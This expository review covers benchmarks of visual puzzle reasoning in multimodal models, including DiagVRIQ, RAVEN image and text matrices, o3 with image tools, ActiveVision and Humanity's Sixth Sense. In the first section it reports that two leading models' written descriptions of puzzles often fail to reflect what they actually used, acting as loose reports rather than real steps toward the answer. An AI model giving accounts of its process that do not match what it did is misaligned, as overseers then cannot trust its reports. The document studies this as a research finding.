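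### A description before the answer

To separate seeing from reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose 209 natural puzzles whose contents fit into words without giving away the rule. This set, DiagVRIQ, has 98 matrices, 51 odd-one-out puzzles and 60 sequences. GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description of each puzzle, and a person checked and corrected it. The test then has three steps:

1. The model describes every panel and answer option, as if to someone who can't see them, and goes on to reason and answer in the same response.
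2. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, compares this description with the reference and accepts or rejects it.
3. The researchers count how often the answer is right when the judge has accepted the description.

Let *D* mean that the judge accepted the description and *A* that the answer was right. The model's overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

P(*A*) = P(*D*) × P(*A* | *D*) + P(not *D*) × P(*A* | not *D*).

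Here P(*A* | *D*) is the share of right answers among the puzzles with an accepted description. For Claude Opus 5, the judge accepted 179 of the 209 descriptions, and 163 of those puzzles had right answers. Claude answered 190 puzzles correctly in all, so it must also have solved 27 of the other 30. Its accuracy is therefore

0.856 × 0.911 + 0.144 × 0.900 = 0.909.

The same counts are available for the other four models in this experiment.

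| Model | Description accepted | Right after an accepted description | Right after a rejected description | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 52.0% (13 of 25) | 23.4% (43 of 184) | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% (90 of 130) | 22.8% (18 of 79) | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% (175 of 193) | 12.5% (2 of 16) | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% (163 of 179) | 90.0% (27 of 30) | 90.9% |
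| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% (156 of 177) | 87.5% (28 of 32) | 88.0% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasize how often models answer correctly once their description of a puzzle has been accepted. The three strongest models still missed between 8.9% and 11.9% of these puzzles, so an accurate description doesn't guarantee a right answer. Each puzzle has four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Allowing for lucky guesses, Claude may have failed to work out about 12% of the puzzles it described correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 16%.

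On puzzles where their descriptions were rejected, the three older models did no better than guessing, as expected if they had misread the puzzle. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on these puzzles as on those where their descriptions were accepted, so they must often have used visual information that their descriptions left out or got wrong. The researchers point out that such models can reason privately before they write anything, so the description may be a loose report rather than a step toward the answer.

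The judge's mistakes can't explain all of this. It agreed with human markers on 92.8% of all the descriptions and disagreed on about 13 of Claude's. Even if it had wrongly rejected all 13, Claude would still have answered at least 14 of the other 17 puzzles correctly.

For the two newest models, the description is therefore a poor guide to what they saw. An accepted description can also mislead, because the judge allows small omissions and does not check whether the description contains enough to solve the puzzle. The one detail that matters may be missing, and the wrong answer then began with an error in seeing the puzzle.

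### Supplying the contents of the picture

In a second experiment, the researchers gave three models the picture along with the reference description, which lists what each panel contains but leaves out the rule. The table shows accuracy without and with the description.

| Model | Matrices | Odd one out | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 21.4% → 36.7% | 39.2% → 49.0% | 25.0% → 66.7% |
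| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.2% → 69.4% | 52.9% → 56.9% | 38.3% → 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% → 89.8% | 84.3% → 90.2% | 80.0% → 83.3% |

Misreading the pictures caused much of the two small models' trouble with sequences. LLaVA still got nearly two thirds of the matrices wrong when given their contents in words, so it also had difficulty finding or applying the rule. GPT-4o gained little from the descriptions because it already described most puzzles correctly. Some of the improvement may come from language models handling words more easily than pictures, rather than from correcting what they misread. The experiment left out Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the description test is hardest to interpret.

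### Tools for inspecting the image

The team also let o3 run code, so it could crop, enlarge and rotate the image. Its average accuracy rose from 33.8% to 50.4% on the abstract puzzles and from 55.8% to 82.7% on the natural ones. Accuracy on matrices rose less, from 35.5% to 46.8% with shapes and from 62.3% to 75.3% with real objects. Accuracy on natural rotation puzzles more than doubled, from 40.2% to 91.8%.

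One likely reason is that a program can carry out a rotation directly, whereas cropping a matrix only gives the solver a better view, and the solver still has to find the rule. The tool also let o3 do calculations and spend more time on each puzzle, so the gains don't measure the effect of better vision alone.

On one abstract matrix, o3 miscounted the circles even after spending almost six minutes, making 13 crops of the image and running a circle detector eight times with different settings. It also missed the rule that a circle that is black in both of the first two panels of a row disappears from the third, much as in XOR.

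Counting and reasoning errors also occurred together in a natural sequence of log piles. o3 counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs, then identified the pattern as the Fibonacci series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, even though its own counts didn't fit that series. It also miscounted the logs in the answer options.

### RAVEN puzzles as pictures, and matrices of text

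In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh gave ten models 140 puzzles from the older RAVEN test, 20 from each of its seven layouts. Each matrix and its eight possible answers appeared in a single image. Small networks trained on such puzzles solve more than 95% of them. The best general-purpose model in the study, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 49.3%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 40.0% and GPT-5 27.9%, while two versions of Grok scored 10.0%, which is no better than guessing.

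These puzzles came from the original RAVEN, so a model could have done very well by comparing the eight answer choices and ignoring the matrix. But every model solved fewer than half of them.

Gemini 3 Pro's errors depended more on the number of rules than on the number of objects. It solved 58% of the puzzles in the three layouts where a panel has one part, but only 26% in the four layouts where a panel has two parts with separate rules. It solved 65% of the puzzles with grids of up to nine objects, but only 25% of those with two objects side by side. PrAE had shown the opposite pattern, because its small misreadings compounded with every extra object. Keeping track of twice as many rules may have been harder for Gemini than seeing the objects, though with 20 puzzles per layout these percentages are only rough estimates.

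The researchers also tried listing the kinds of rule that might apply, which made no reliable difference. They conclude that the difficulty lies in abstract reasoning itself, but a list of rules also wouldn't help a model that has misread the panels.

Their text version has 200 other matrices, with a string of characters in each cell. One rule might make the strings in a row 3, 5 and 7 characters long, and another might make the number of capital vowels rise down a column. Solvers either chose from eight answers or wrote their own string, which a program checked against the rules.

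| Solver | RAVEN images | Text, choosing an answer | Text, writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 22.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 10.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People | 81.4% | 43.0% | 44.4% |

When the models chose from eight answers, all three beat the nine people who tried the text puzzles, but Claude did worse than people when it had to write its own answer. All three did far worse than people on images. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle particularly with pictures. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence because the text matrices aren't transcriptions of the RAVEN puzzles. Their rules involve counting letters and checking alphabetical order, which people find laborious. The human score on images, which most papers quote as 84.4%, comes from the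 original RAVEN study, which had different participants. ConceptARC offers a better comparison because models received the same puzzles as text and as images.

Video generators can attempt a matrix by drawing the missing panel. In late 2025, Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, gave six of them 15 Raven-style matrices with no answers to choose from. OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 11 (73%), and the six models averaged 42%. Sora 2 did well when shapes or numbers changed in a regular way but had trouble with rotation and with several rules at once. With only 15 puzzles, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

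### Puzzles that mainly test looking

Two other tests from 2026 are difficult mainly because they require looking carefully or drawing everyday conclusions from a scene. Neither tests whether a solver can apply an abstract rule to new stimuli, but both help explain why models that do well on text puzzles can fail on pictures.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 85 puzzles that require looking back at the image repeatedly. The solver might follow a rope through a tangle or count the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle.

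The models usually lost a path within its first one or two steps, and they missed a larger share of objects when there were more to count. Longer reasoning barely helped. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, but cost almost a hundred times as much per puzzle. Writing image-processing programs helped more, and an agent built on Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6%. But the programs often misread shadows and textures, and the agents missed errors that a person could have spotted by looking at the result.

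Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 25 models 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stops running after a bus. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly and people answered 93.1%. The team sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the models by cause:

- Perception accounted for 53%. These errors concern things visible in the picture, such as an object's size or the direction it faces.
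- "Latent inference" accounted for 41%. Here the model failed to infer something the picture doesn't show, such as a motive or an earlier event.
- Reasoning accounted for 5%. In these cases the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The 5% figure for reasoning depends on a narrow definition, since many people would also count working out what happened before a photograph was taken as reasoning. The team also excluded questions that require calculation or specialist knowledge, which leaves less room for purely logical mistakes. A matrix with several rules gives a solver many more chances to reason badly, so the figure can't be applied to Raven-style tests.

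One question does resemble a matrix rule. The labels on a row of beakers rise in equal steps, and the solver has to supply a hidden one. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the questions about patterns at its highest effort. Across all the models, 61% of the errors on these questions came from misidentifying objects or misjudging sizes, so models often failed before they had the right values to put into a rule.

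Scores on this test have risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the three leading models in VRIQ, scored 30.0% and 30.5%, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.6% and 44.6%. Claude Opus 5 used an average of 2,888 reasoning tokens per question, nearly three times the output that VRIQ allowed it. VRIQ's figures may therefore understate both what Claude Opus 5 could do and what the best models can do now. Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.
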